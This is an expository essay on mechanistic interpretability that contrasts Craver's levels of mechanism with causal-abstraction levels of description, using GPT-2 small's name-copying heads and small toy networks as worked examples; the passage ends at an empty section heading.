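# Levels of abstraction and levels of mechanism in interpreting neural networks

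## What "level" means when a neural network is explained

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by studying its internal parts and computations. Its papers often contain sentences like "at a higher level, these heads copy the name". The heads are small units of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the name is the word that should come next in a text, such as "Anna" after "After Anna and Tom reached the office, Tom handed a letter to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about four in five prompts of this kind right. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) traced the behaviour to several groups of heads. One group is called the Name Mover Heads because they copy a name from earlier in the text to the place where the model makes its prediction.

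"At a higher level" can mean two things in that sentence. It can refer to parts, meaning that the heads together form a larger piece of the network than any one head, or any one number inside a head, and that this larger piece copies the name. It can also refer to description, meaning that "copy the name" describes the same heads but leaves out most of the detail about their vectors and weights. Both readings can be true of the same heads, which is probably why the ambiguity rarely bothers anyone until an argument depends on it.

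### The pieces of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. The model has twelve successive *layers*, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP. Each block reads the residual stream and adds its output back to it. For the attention block, *Weight Patching* (2026) writes this step as $Z' = Z + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(Z))$, where $Z$ is the residual stream entering the block and Norm rescales it. Because the blocks only add to the stream, an attention head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats components in distant layers as connected.

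An *attention head* is one of twelve parallel units in each attention block. It moves information between tokens by giving every token so far a weight, then adding a transformed mixture of their information to the current token's stream. "Attending" to a token just means giving it a large weight. At the end of the prompt about the letter, a Name Mover Head puts much of its weight on "Anna" and adds a vector that makes "Anna" more likely as the next word.

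A *neuron* in the feed-forward block takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's *activation*. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream, so a neuron with activation zero adds nothing. Researchers also use "activation" more widely for any number or vector that the network computes on a particular input, as opposed to the weights, which are the same for every input.

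A *feature* is a pattern of activations, usually a direction in the space of possible activations, that a researcher treats as one meaningful variable. For instance, one direction might track how positive a text's tone is, even if no single neuron does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field uses "feature" both for the internal pattern and for what the pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Questions about levels concern the internal pattern.

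### Causal models and interventions

Claims about what a head or a neuron contributes are causal claims, and interpretability researchers have borrowed a formal tool for them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines a *causal model* as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that sets its value from the values of the others. The two variables in its smallest example are X, a digit from 0 to 9 that is 0 by default, and Y, which is true exactly when X is greater than 5, so Y is false by default.

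A neural network is also a causal model, whose variables are activations and whose functions are operations such as weighted sums. Nobody has a complete causal model of a brain or an economy, but researchers can have one of a network as soon as training ends. The only difficulty is that no person can understand it.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a model to see what effect it has. For example, we can set Y to true regardless of X, which removes Y's dependence on X. We can also replace Y's function so that Y becomes true when X is at most 5.

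An *interchange intervention* sets a variable to the value it would have had on another input. For example, suppose a model adds three numbers in two steps, first S = a + b and then S + c. On the input 1, 2, 3 it outputs 6. On the input 4, 5, 6, S is 9. Setting S to 9 in the run on 1, 2, 3 changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The same operation on a network is called activation patching. *MURANO* (2026) describes it as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the corresponding place in a run on another, and measuring how the output changes.

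*Ablation* removes a part's normal contribution. Setting S to zero in the adding model turns the output for 1, 2, 3 into 3. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) sets the activations of chosen neurons in a network to zero and leaves the other neurons alone. But zero may be a value the part never takes in ordinary use, in which case a drop in performance may show only that the rest of the network received something strange. Some researchers therefore substitute an average value or, in resampling ablation, the part's activation on a different text of the same kind. Resampling ablation is the same operation as an interchange intervention, but it is used to find out what the network loses without the part, rather than to test whether a particular replacement has the effect that a hypothesis predicts.

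### Three questions about any talk of levels

In *Levels* (2015), Carl Craver, a philosopher who works on explanation in neuroscience, uses three questions to find out which sense of "level" someone is using. He asks what kinds of items the person is sorting, what puts two items at different levels, and what puts two items at the same level. With levels of size, for example, the items are objects, and two objects are at different levels when one is larger than the other. A puffin and a porcupine are at the same level because they are about equally big.

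Craver focuses mainly on levels of mechanism, which relate the activity of a working whole to the activities of its components. A component is one level below the whole because it is a part whose activity contributes to what the whole does. In this sense, a Name Mover Head's copying is below the model's completion of the sentence. Craver says only that two components of one mechanism are at the same level when neither is a component of the other, and that nothing of interest follows from this.

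Levels of abstraction are levels of description, and for neural networks the descriptions are causal models of the same system. A map turns the lower-level model into the higher-level one by discarding information while preserving the effects of interventions. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a computer, which one model can describe as hardware operating on bits of memory and another as the assembly code that the hardware implements. Being at the same level is more clearly defined for abstraction than for mechanisms. Two models that translate one-to-one into each other, as when someone rotates the axes of activation space, keep the same detail and so have the same granularity. But if each model discards different information, the abstraction relation alone may not rank them.

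Philosophers had distinguished levels of abstraction from levels of mechanism before the issue came up for neural networks. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (2007), Craver and Bechtel list levels of abstraction among the things scientists call levels, along with levels of description, explanation, function and several others. They say these are not the same and confine themselves to levels of mechanism. Craver later argued that conclusions that follow from one use of the word only occasionally follow from another, and he repeated the caution in a conference abstract, *Defending Levels* (2022).

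A component cannot be bigger than the mechanism that contains it, and a mechanism can do things that none of its components can do alone. Neither point applies to levels of description. Assembly code is not a bigger object than the hardware, and describing a computer in assembly code rather than bits gives it no new abilities.

Even careful researchers slip from one sense of "level" to the other. Williams and colleagues use Craver's picture of mechanisms nested within mechanisms to argue against the idea that a network has one true decomposition. They write that no single "level of description" has a special claim to be mechanistic, since there are just different levels of mechanisms, and they cite causal abstraction in a footnote as a related development. Their pluralism may well be right about both parts and descriptions, but the nesting of parts supports it only for parts, so pluralism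 about descriptions needs a separate argument.

### Two meanings of "mechanism"

The word "mechanism" is also ambiguous. Causal modellers use it for the function that determines a single variable's value. In the two-variable example from Geiger and colleagues, the rule that makes Y true when X exceeds 5 is Y's mechanism, and ordinary interventions are cases of "mechanism replacement". Craver and Bechtel use the word for a set of entities and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. Y's rule has no working parts, so it is not a mechanism in their sense. A causal model of Craver and Bechtel's kind of mechanism would normally need many variables.

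*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, uses "mechanism" as philosophers do, for organised parts, when it treats a network as a complex system of multiple mechanisms. Definitions of causal abstraction use the word for the causal modeller's rule, which could confuse a reader who comes to them straight from the survey. It is safer to call that rule the "variable's function" and keep "mechanism" for organised parts.

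### Marr's levels, size and depth

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to analyse an information-processing system: what it computes and why, what representations and algorithm it uses, and what hardware carries the algorithm out. These are not levels of mechanism because, as Craver points out, all three describe the same system as a whole, and the algorithm is not a part of the computation.

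That brings Marr's levels close to levels of abstraction, but the two differ. Marr's scheme has exactly three levels, while a hierarchy of abstractions can have more or fewer. What a system computes can also depend on its surroundings. In Craver's example, a subtraction algorithm performs division when its inputs are logarithms, which a map from the system's internals alone would not reveal. Researchers also disagree about where their own work falls in Marr's scheme. Geiger and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level, while *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places it at the level of implementation.

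Size gives another way to order levels. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes components at different "levels of granularity", with layers, attention heads and neurons as examples. This order only partly follows which components contain which. Layers contain both heads and neurons, but heads do not contain the neurons of a feed-forward block, which are in another block and write to the residual stream separately. A head is above a neuron on this list only because it is larger.

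Two more uses are common in work on networks. A "higher" layer is one that comes later in the order of processing. A "high-level" feature is often one that stands for an abstract concept, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explicitly distinguishes this sense from the level of abstraction of an explanation. For example, a direction that tracks sarcasm would be high-level because sarcasm is an abstract concept, but it could still be part of a very detailed description of the network.

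### Why evidence for one relation is not evidence for the other

Research practice roughly follows the two relations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the field's work into finding a minimal piece of the network responsible for a behaviour and then interpreting that piece. Méloux and colleagues (2025) hold in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a satisfactory explanation needs both a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its place in the network. Researchers can find the piece and still have no interpretation of it, as the prompt about the letter shows.

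Four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition Heads, steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. If ablating these four heads made the model answer "Tom", the repeated name, that would be good evidence that they are components of the mechanism that produces the right answer, but hardly any evidence about how to describe their output. The output might carry the name to ignore ("not Tom") or the position to ignore ("not the second name"), and ablation would remove the information in either case.

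An interchange intervention can distinguish these. We run the model on the same text with the names in the opposite order, "After Tom and Anna reached the office, Tom handed a letter to", record the four heads' output, and insert it into the original run. If the output carries the name, it still means "not Tom", and the answer stays Anna. If it carries the position, it now means "not the first name". The first name in the original text is Anna, so the answer should shift towards Tom. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the signal is mainly about position. An algorithm with the variable "position of the repeated name" is therefore a better abstraction of these heads in GPT-2 small than one with the variable "repeated name", although the four heads are components in both cases.

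Conversely, a coarse description of a network's algorithm can fit without showing which neurons matter. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that learned to compare two pairs of shapes and judge whether both pairs match or both fail to match. Its method is not apparent from its weights. But after a learned rotation, a hidden layer's activations fit a simple algorithm that checks each pair for a match and then compares the answers. Each intermediate variable in the algorithm corresponds to directions in activation space that may involve every neuron in the layer. The fit supports the coarse description, but it does not identify any single neuron as the one that checks the first pair. Finding out which neurons matter still requires ablating them.

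## Levels of mechanism: components inside a working whole

Craver and Bechtel define levels of mechanism in terms of components. X is at a lower level than S exactly when X is a component of the mechanism for something S does. To be a component, X must be among the entities and activities whose organisation makes S do that thing. Craver worked out this sense of "component" mainly for brains and other organs. In a neural network, ablating a neuron can help to show that it is a component, in this sense, of something the network does.

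In *Levels*, Craver is stricter about what can be at a level. He excludes bare objects because we explain an object's features and activities, such as why an elephant has large ears or how it circulates its blood, rather than the object itself. He therefore compares what the whole does, S's $\psi$-ing, with what the part does, X's $\phi$-ing. X's $\phi$-ing is at a lower level than S's $\psi$-ing if and only if it is part of S's $\psi$-ing in space and time and is relevant to it.

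His main example is an animal learning its way through a maze. The learning is at the top level. One level down, the hippocampus, a region of the brain, forms a kind of map of the maze. It can do this partly because, at the next level down, synapses between its pyramidal cells become stronger, a process called long-term potentiation. Below that are NMDA receptors, ion channels whose opening helps cause the strengthening. Neuroscientists can continue down into the chemistry of the receptor protein.

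### Why being inside the whole is not enough

Craver uses the example of a dog, Spike, who can be divided into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections. These are spatial parts, but no biologist would explain how Spike runs by describing what each quarter does. Conversely, some components are not ordinary objects. A synapse consists of the end of one cell, a piece of another and the gap between them, and these count as one component because together they pass on a signal.

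A part can be active at the right moment and still be irrelevant. Many brain scans measure changes in blood flow that occur when people perform a mental task. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver excludes these changes from the mechanism because preventing them would not prevent the person from performing the task. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote the passage as evidence that he wanted his account to identify which parts don't belong to a mechanism as well as which do.

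Components of a mechanism must also be organised. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, compares the circulatory system with a glass of gin. The gin's volume is an *aggregate* property, which depends on how much of each part there is but not on how the parts interact, so stirring doesn't change it. A heart and a kidney, by contrast, cannot swap places, and removing either changes much more than the total amount of tissue. Real systems often combine aggregation and organisation. For example, the current through an ion channel is roughly a sum over ions, even when the channel belongs to a highly organised mechanism.

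### Changing the part, then engaging the whole

In 2007, Craver proposed *mutual manipulability* as a test of whether a part is relevant. The activity of a part X is relevant to the activity of the whole S if changing X's activity changes S's, and changing S's activity changes X's. The relation this test is meant to detect is usually called *constitutive relevance*.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the test with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. To find out whether a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML is a component of this behaviour, we first change the part and watch the whole. We can silence ALML, tap the head and see whether the worm still reverses, or stimulate ALML with a current and see whether it reverses without a tap. Then we trigger the whole behaviour and watch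 the part, by tapping the head of an intact worm and recording from ALML as the worm backs up.

If the test succeeds in both directions, ALML is relevant. If it fails in both, ALML is irrelevant under the 2007 account, and if it succeeds in only one, the matter is undecided. Recording is not enough. Changes in blood flow, for example, reliably accompany the task, but preventing them leaves the person able to do it.

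### Why a whole does not cause what its own parts do

Craver and Bechtel deny that parts and wholes cause changes in each other, although the test looks like a test for causation in both directions. They rely on the philosopher David Lewis's principle that a cause and its effect must be distinct events that do not overlap. Saying a whole sentence does not cause me to say its first half, because saying the first half is part of saying the sentence.

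Many apparent counterexamples involve only a difference in size. A virus can kill a general, but the virus is not a component of the general, so this is ordinary causation between a small thing and a large one. A harder case is a game of tennis. When Hal starts to play, his muscle cells use more glucose, so the activity of the whole man seems to change the chemistry of his cells. Craver and Bechtel reply that Hal's playing partly consists of nerve signals reaching his muscles. Those signals make the muscles contract and use up their energy store, which speeds up the breakdown of glucose. The causal steps are all between parts, while the signals are related to the playing as part to whole. Craver and Bechtel call this combination of causal and part-whole relations a "mechanistically mediated effect".

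Claims of causation from part to whole are often ambiguous. "Long-term potentiation" can mean the process of strengthening a synapse or the strengthened synapse that results. Craver accepts that the opening of an NMDA receptor causes the result, but not that it causes the process, because the opening is a stage of that process. Similarly, in a language model, an attention head's output can cause the word "Anna" to get a high score, but it does not cause the process of completing the sentence, which includes the head's activity.

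### The objection from fat-handed interventions

If wholes do not cause what their parts do, it is unclear what it could mean to intervene on a whole and watch a part respond. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, used this problem to argue that mutual manipulability is self-defeating. Craver took his notion of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on one variable, made to test its effect on another, must affect the second variable only through the first. Otherwise a change in the second might have nothing to do with the first.

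Their example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The touch releases potassium ions in certain cells, the cells lose pressure, their tissue collapses and the leaf moves. Suppose we touch the leaf to change its movement and see whether the release of potassium changes too. The movement *supervenes* on what the cells do, which means that it cannot change unless something in the cells also changes. The touch must therefore affect both. It cannot affect one through the other, because neither the whole nor its parts cause what the other does, so it must affect them by separate routes. Such an intervention is called "fat-handed", and Woodward's definition excludes it.

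If every component had to pass the test with ideal interventions, nothing would be a component of anything. Craver and colleagues answer that the test was only meant to be sufficient, so something could fail it and still be a component. Baumgartner and Gebharter read the 2007 texts differently, but even as a sufficient condition the test is no use to an experimenter, because nothing can pass it with ideal interventions.

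Loosening the definition to allow fat-handed interventions creates another problem. The touch alone would then explain why the movement and the potassium change together, so the experiment would give no reason to think that one is part of the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter propose that scientists look for other ways to change the movement. If every one they find also changes something in the cells, the best explanation is that the cells' activity makes up the movement. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe the theory that grew out of this proposal, the No De-Coupling account. It holds that constitution best explains why nobody can change the whole without changing its components. The evidence is always inductive, since the next experiment might find a cause that moves the leaf without changing the cells.

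### Treating the whole as a process

Craver and colleagues concede that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts. They keep the experiments but describe them differently. The behaviour to be explained becomes a process that starts with an input, $\psi_{in}$ (the tap), and ends with an output, $\psi_{out}$ (the reversal). "Engaging the whole" now just means supplying the input. They hold that four results together are enough to establish that a part is relevant:

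- When the input is present, inhibiting the part changes or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the part brings about the output.
- When the input is present and the output follows, the part is active.
- The activity in the stimulation and inhibition experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity recorded when the input is present.

The matching condition in the last item rules out treating ALML's firing as a step on a path from brushing the worm's head to cell death. Brushing makes ALML fire faster, and firing fast enough can kill the neuron, but brushing never makes it fire that fast.

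On this view, saying that a component is constitutively relevant means that it lies causally between the input and the output. Harinen (2014) had earlier called a similar idea "causal inbetweenness" in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*. The experiments no longer require an effect to pass from a whole to its parts, so the objection about fat-handed interventions does not apply.

Baumgartner and Casini think this approach gives up too much. Once the worm's behaviour is defined as a relation between inputs and outputs, tapping the worm changes the input but not the behaviour. Changing the behaviour would require something like rewiring the worm's brain. In their view, this leaves only the ordinary search for causes along a path, not a separate kind of explanation. That may matter to a philosopher who wants constitution to be a distinctive relation, but it matters less for finding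 out which heads a transformer uses.

Their counterexample is more troubling for research on networks. They construct a system with a background condition that can take three values. At one value, inhibiting a part changes the output. At another, stimulating the part produces the output. The input activates the part only at the third. All four requirements are met if each experiment is run at a value where it succeeds, but there is no single value at which the input influences the output through the part. Something similar could happen with a language model if a researcher averages over many prompts. A head might respond to the repeated name in some prompts and affect the answer only in others, and the averages would make it look like a link between the two. Running the experiments on the same prompts and checking the results prompt by prompt would expose the problem.

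### Same level, and levels of what

Povich and Craver point out in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are at a higher or lower level than horses, because they are not components in the same mechanism and neither is part of the other.

Within a mechanism, two components are at the same level as long as neither is part of the other, which has an odd consequence. Suppose a mechanism has components A and B, neither of which is part of the other, and B has a component C. A is at the same level as both B and C, although C is below B. Craver credits the puzzle to Lindley Darden and accepts the result, because his account has no horizontal layers for A to belong to.

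Levels of mechanism are therefore local. A pyramidal cell may be a component in some of its hippocampus's activities but not in others, and it is below the hippocampus only with respect to the activities in which it is a component. A cell in the hippocampus is not below a kidney, even though kidneys are made of cells. Some philosophers think that a notion this minimal amounts to giving up on levels, and Craver was still answering that charge in 2025.

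Locality partly supports Williams and colleagues' view that a network has no single correct decomposition. If an attention head helps to complete names but not to close brackets, the network has different components for the two behaviours. But this does not show that either behaviour has several equally good decompositions.

### Does relevance chain?

Spatial parthood is transitive. If a screw is inside a motor and the motor is inside a car, the screw is inside the car. Parthood is less simple when it depends on relevance. In Craver's example, Eric belongs to a championship pool team. His hair is part of him, and he is part of the team, but the hair is not part of the team and does nothing for its victory. His arm muscles do contribute, because their contraction helps make a shot, which helps the team win. Craver concludes that parthood is transitive, at least in many contexts, if we count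 only the relevant parts at each step.

But a part that is relevant to the activity one level up may not be relevant to the activity at the top. For example, a toy attention head receives the number 1 and multiplies it by two weights, 3 and 5, to output (3, 5). The rest of the model uses the first number as the score for "Anna" and ignores the second. "Tom" gets a score of 2 from elsewhere, and the model answers with the higher-scoring name. The weight 5 therefore affects the head's output but not the model's answer.

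| Change | Head's output | Score for "Anna" | Score for "Tom" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 5) | 3 | 2 | Anna |
| Remove the head | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | Tom |
| Set the first weight to 0 | (0, 5) | 0 | 2 | Tom |
| Set the second weight to 0 | (3, 0) | 3 | 2 | Anna |

The second weight is relevant to the head's producing (3, 5), which is relevant to the answer, but the second weight is not relevant to the answer. Unlike Eric's hair, this weight helps the component do what we picked it out as a component for doing. The problem arises because "producing (3, 5)" includes more than the answer depends on. If we say instead that the head gives "Anna" a score of 3, the second weight is no longer relevant to what the head does, and relevance to what the head does again implies relevance to the answer.

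Craver also holds that we should choose parts relative to the highest activity in the hierarchy. By that standard, the second weight is not a component of the mechanism for the answer. This restores transitivity, but only by requiring every component to be relevant to the top activity. So a researcher who has worked out how every weight contributes to a head's output still has to test which weights matter for the model's answer.

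### From a single weight to the whole model

A transformer's levels of mechanism branch rather than forming a single sequence from weight to neuron, head, group of heads and model. A weight can be below a neuron in a feed-forward block, and a different weight can be below an attention head, but the neuron is not below the head because it is not part of what the head does. If the neuron and the head both contribute to completing the name, Darden's puzzle applies to them. The neuron is then at the same level as both the head and the weights inside the head.

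Weights raise a further difficulty because they stay fixed while the model runs. We can ablate a weight and see the answer change, but recording it gives the same number on every prompt. Craver and colleagues describe a similar case, the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle that joins the pedal cranks. The bicycle will not go without it, but pedalling does not change it. They count it as a component that their test cannot detect. Baumgartner and Casini object that something pedalling does not affect cannot lie causally between the pedalling and the motion, and that if all such standing conditions count, gravity becomes a component too. A simple way to avoid this dispute for a transformer is to treat the multiplication, rather than the weight, as the component. The product of a weight and an incoming activation does change with the prompt, and later computations depend on it.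 This also fits Craver's view that activities, rather than objects, have levels.

Heads fit the test better. We can engage the whole and watch the part by recording a head's activations while the model completes a name. The recording can show that the head attends to "Anna" at the right moment, but the head might still be active without contributing to the task, like the blood flow in a brain scan. Ablating the head supplies the other half of the test by showing whether the answer depends on it. An interchange intervention can serve as the stimulation experiment. It makes the matching condition easier to meet than multiplying an activation by some large number does, because the inserted activation is one the head really takes on another prompt. That prompt still has to be of the relevant kind.

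A group of attention heads is a level of its own only if the group does something. Twelve heads chosen at random are just an arbitrary piece of the network. The Name Mover Heads do have a common effect, but much of it is the sum of the vectors they add to the residual stream, so the group is closer to an aggregate than to an organised mechanism. The S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads are more organised in relation to each other, because the S-Inhibition Heads have to act first and what they write changes where the Name Mover Heads attend.

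Ablation can also miss a component. When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, the model still largely preferred the right name, because other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. Craver and colleagues discuss a similar problem with kidneys. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one may have no visible effect, even if both were working before. Their test gives only a sufficient condition for relevance, so the lack of an effect does not show that the removed kidney was irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a small effect from ablating the Name Mover Heads does not show that they were not contributing.

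Unlike the second kidney, which normally works alongside the first, the backup heads do little of the copying until the Name Mover Heads are gone. A researcher can measure how much the Name Mover Heads were contributing by ablating them while holding the later heads at their activations from the undamaged run, which prevents the backup heads from responding. Ablating both groups together shows whether the model can complete the name without either. The backup heads are components of what the model can still do after damage, but the case for calling them components of what it does on an ordinary run is much weaker, so anyone who calls them components needs to specify which behaviour they mean.

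## Levels of abstraction: maps that discard information

We move to a lower level of mechanism by taking a system apart, and to a higher level of abstraction by describing the same system with fewer distinctions. Some distinctions can be dropped without harm, but dropping others makes the description wrong about causes and effects.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the history of cholesterol research. Researchers once treated total cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease, but diet experiments gave conflicting results about whether raising it did harm or good. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. If one diet adds ten units of LDL and another adds ten units of HDL, both raise the total by ten but have opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol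 by ten therefore has no definite effect. A model whose only variables are total cholesterol and heart disease will be wrong about one of the diets, whatever function connects the two.

Rubenstein and colleagues turned this lesson into a definition, the *exact transformation*, which specifies when two causal models give consistent results under interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that pairs of largely unrelated models could satisfy the definition, and tightened it in stages. Geiger and colleagues adapted this work to neural networks in a paper finalized in 2025. They left out the probabilities of the earlier theory, because a network's input determines its activations, and allowed interventions on quantities spread over many neurons.

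### Two routes to the same state

Write L for the low-level model, such as a network, and H for the high-level model, such as a proposed algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L when

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(I)})$$

for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ covers. Here $L_I$ is the low-level model after the intervention. "Solve" gives the values that all the variables take together, which for a network just means running it and recording every activation. The map $\tau$ (tau) turns a complete set of low-level values into a set of high-level values. The map $\omega$ (omega) turns a low-level intervention into a high-level one.

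We can picture the equation as a square with $I$ in the top left corner. If we go down and then across, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state with $\tau$. If we go across first, we translate the intervention with $\omega$ and then run the algorithm under the translated intervention. The square "commutes" if both routes always end at the same high-level state.

Beckers and Halpern give the example of a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements to influence 99 voters. The low-level model has a variable for each vote. The high-level model has only the total for each of three groups of 33 voters who respond to the advertisements in the same way, and a variable for which side won. Running an advertisement in the low-level model and adding up the votes gives the same totals as running it in the high-level model. But $\omega$ does not have to map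 every low-level intervention to a high-level one. Forcing the third voter to vote yes, for example, has no high-level counterpart, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 voters.

The definition puts two conditions on $\omega$. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that every setting of the algorithm can be produced in the network. The map must also preserve order, so if one low-level intervention only adds a step to another, the same must hold for their translations. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example of a map that doesn't preserve order. Suppose the low-level variables are A, which is normally 1, and B, and the high-level model has only their sum. Setting B to 0 translates to "set the sum to 1", and setting both to 0 translates to "set the sum to 0". The resulting states all match. But after setting B to 0, moving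 to the second intervention only requires setting A as well in the low-level model, while in the high-level model it requires undoing the first intervention.

### Why matching results are not enough

An exact transformation is weak evidence of anything if $\omega$ covers few interventions. In the extreme case, where the only permitted intervention is to leave the model alone, even two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. Beckers and Halpern show this by letting $\tau$ map every state of one model to the single state that the other reaches when left alone.

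A subtler example has two models with the same variables, A and B. In the copying model, B takes its value from A. In the unconnected model, neither variable affects the other. Suppose the only interventions allowed are setting A in the copying model and setting both A and B to the same value in the unconnected one. Every allowed intervention leaves A and B equal, so the square commutes even if $\tau$ changes nothing, although A causes B in only one of the models. The problem is that $\omega$ pairs "set A to 1" with "set A and B to 1", and this pairing doesn't follow from $\tau$.

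Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to let $\tau$ determine $\omega$ and to require $\tau$ to reach every state of the high-level model. Their strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, also requires each high-level variable to summarise its own separate group of low-level variables. They expect this version to be the most useful in practice.

Geiger and colleagues build it from an *alignment*, which has two parts. The first divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, with one group $\Pi_X$ for each high-level variable $X$ and a leftover group $\Pi_\bot$ for any variables that the high-level model leaves out. The second is a map $\pi_X$ for each high-level variable, which turns the values of its group into a value of $X$. The map can be undefined for combinations of activations that never occur.

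An alignment fixes both $\tau$ and $\omega$. We translate a state by applying each $\pi_X$ to its group, and we translate an intervention that sets whole groups by applying the same maps to the values it sets. H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under $\tau$ and $\omega$. A researcher can choose the alignment but cannot then adjust $\omega$ to make the results come out right.

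Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus about which of several related definitions of abstraction suits which situation. They propose a stricter definition than constructive abstraction, which requires only that interventions have matching effects. Under their definition, each high-level variable's function must also correspond to some arrangement of low-level functions.

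### Dropping variables, merging variables, merging values

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They demonstrate these on a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It has three hidden neurons and an output:

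$$Y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$$

ReLU is a non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. So at most one of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ is positive, and that one equals the gap between the inputs. The network works because adding the gap between two numbers to their sum gives twice the larger number.

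| Inputs | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | $Y_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 9 and 1 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

We start by dropping $Y_3$. We must now compute the sum directly from the inputs, so the output's function becomes $\frac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$. For inputs 3 and 5, this gives $\frac{1}{2}(0 + 2 + 3 + 5) = 5$, as before. We have lost only the ability to describe an intervention on $Y_3$.

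Next we merge $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ into one variable, $Y^*$, whose value is the pair of numbers. For 3 and 5, $Y^*$ is (0, 2). $Y^*$ keeps both numbers, but in the new model we can't set $Y_1$ while leaving $Y_2$ alone.

Finally, we merge values by setting $Y^*$ to 1 if $Y_1$ is above zero and to 0 otherwise. (Geiger and colleagues print the condition as $Y_1 \geq 0$, but $Y_1$ is never negative, so that would make $Y^*$ always 1.) The output function then returns $x_1$ if $Y^*$ is 1 and $x_2$ if it is 0. The result looks like something a programmer would write to compare two numbers and pick the larger.

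Merging values often improves an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. The better explanation is that the target was red, because "red" merges the shades that make no difference to whether the bird pecks.

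### A well-defined map that gives no abstraction

Compare-and-pick returns the right answer for every pair of inputs, but it no longer matches the network when we intervene on $Y^*$. Suppose we run the network on 3 and 5 and set $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ to 8 and 0, their values on inputs 9 and 1. The network then outputs $\frac{1}{2}(8 + 0 + 8) = 8$. In the algorithm, the same intervention sets $Y^*$ to 1, so the algorithm picks the first input and returns 3. Geiger and colleagues present each step of the example as a constructive abstraction, but the last step qualifies only if we restrict interventions to the inputs.

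The reason is the same as for cholesterol. $Y_1 = 8$ and $Y_1 = 1$ both become $Y^* = 1$, but on the inputs 3 and 5 the first makes the network output 8 and the second makes it output 4.5. No high-level function can return both outputs for the same intervention.

Geiger and colleagues give a minimal example of this problem in the preprint of their paper. A variable X can be 0 or 1, and Y is X + 2. The alignment maps X to a high-level variable Z that is "True" whichever value X has, and maps Y to a variable W with the same value as Y. This map is well defined, since every low-level state has exactly one translation. But setting X to 0 makes W equal 2 and setting X to 1 makes W equal 3, even though both interventions translate to "set Z to True". An alignment can give an abstraction only if interventions with the same translation have the same high-level effects.

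We can repair the maximum example by merging the values differently. Let D be $Y_1 + Y_2$, which is the gap between the inputs, and let the output be $\frac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + D)$. Taking $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ from the run on 9 and 1 now sets D to 8, and the algorithm returns 8, as the network does. The algorithm matches the network for every intervention on the pair. The network is therefore better described as averaging the inputs and adding half the gap. This algorithm keeps the size of the gap and discards which input was larger, whereas compare-and-pick keeps which input was larger and discards the size of the gap. Both algorithms always return the maximum, so we can't tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone.

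### Recoding the variables first

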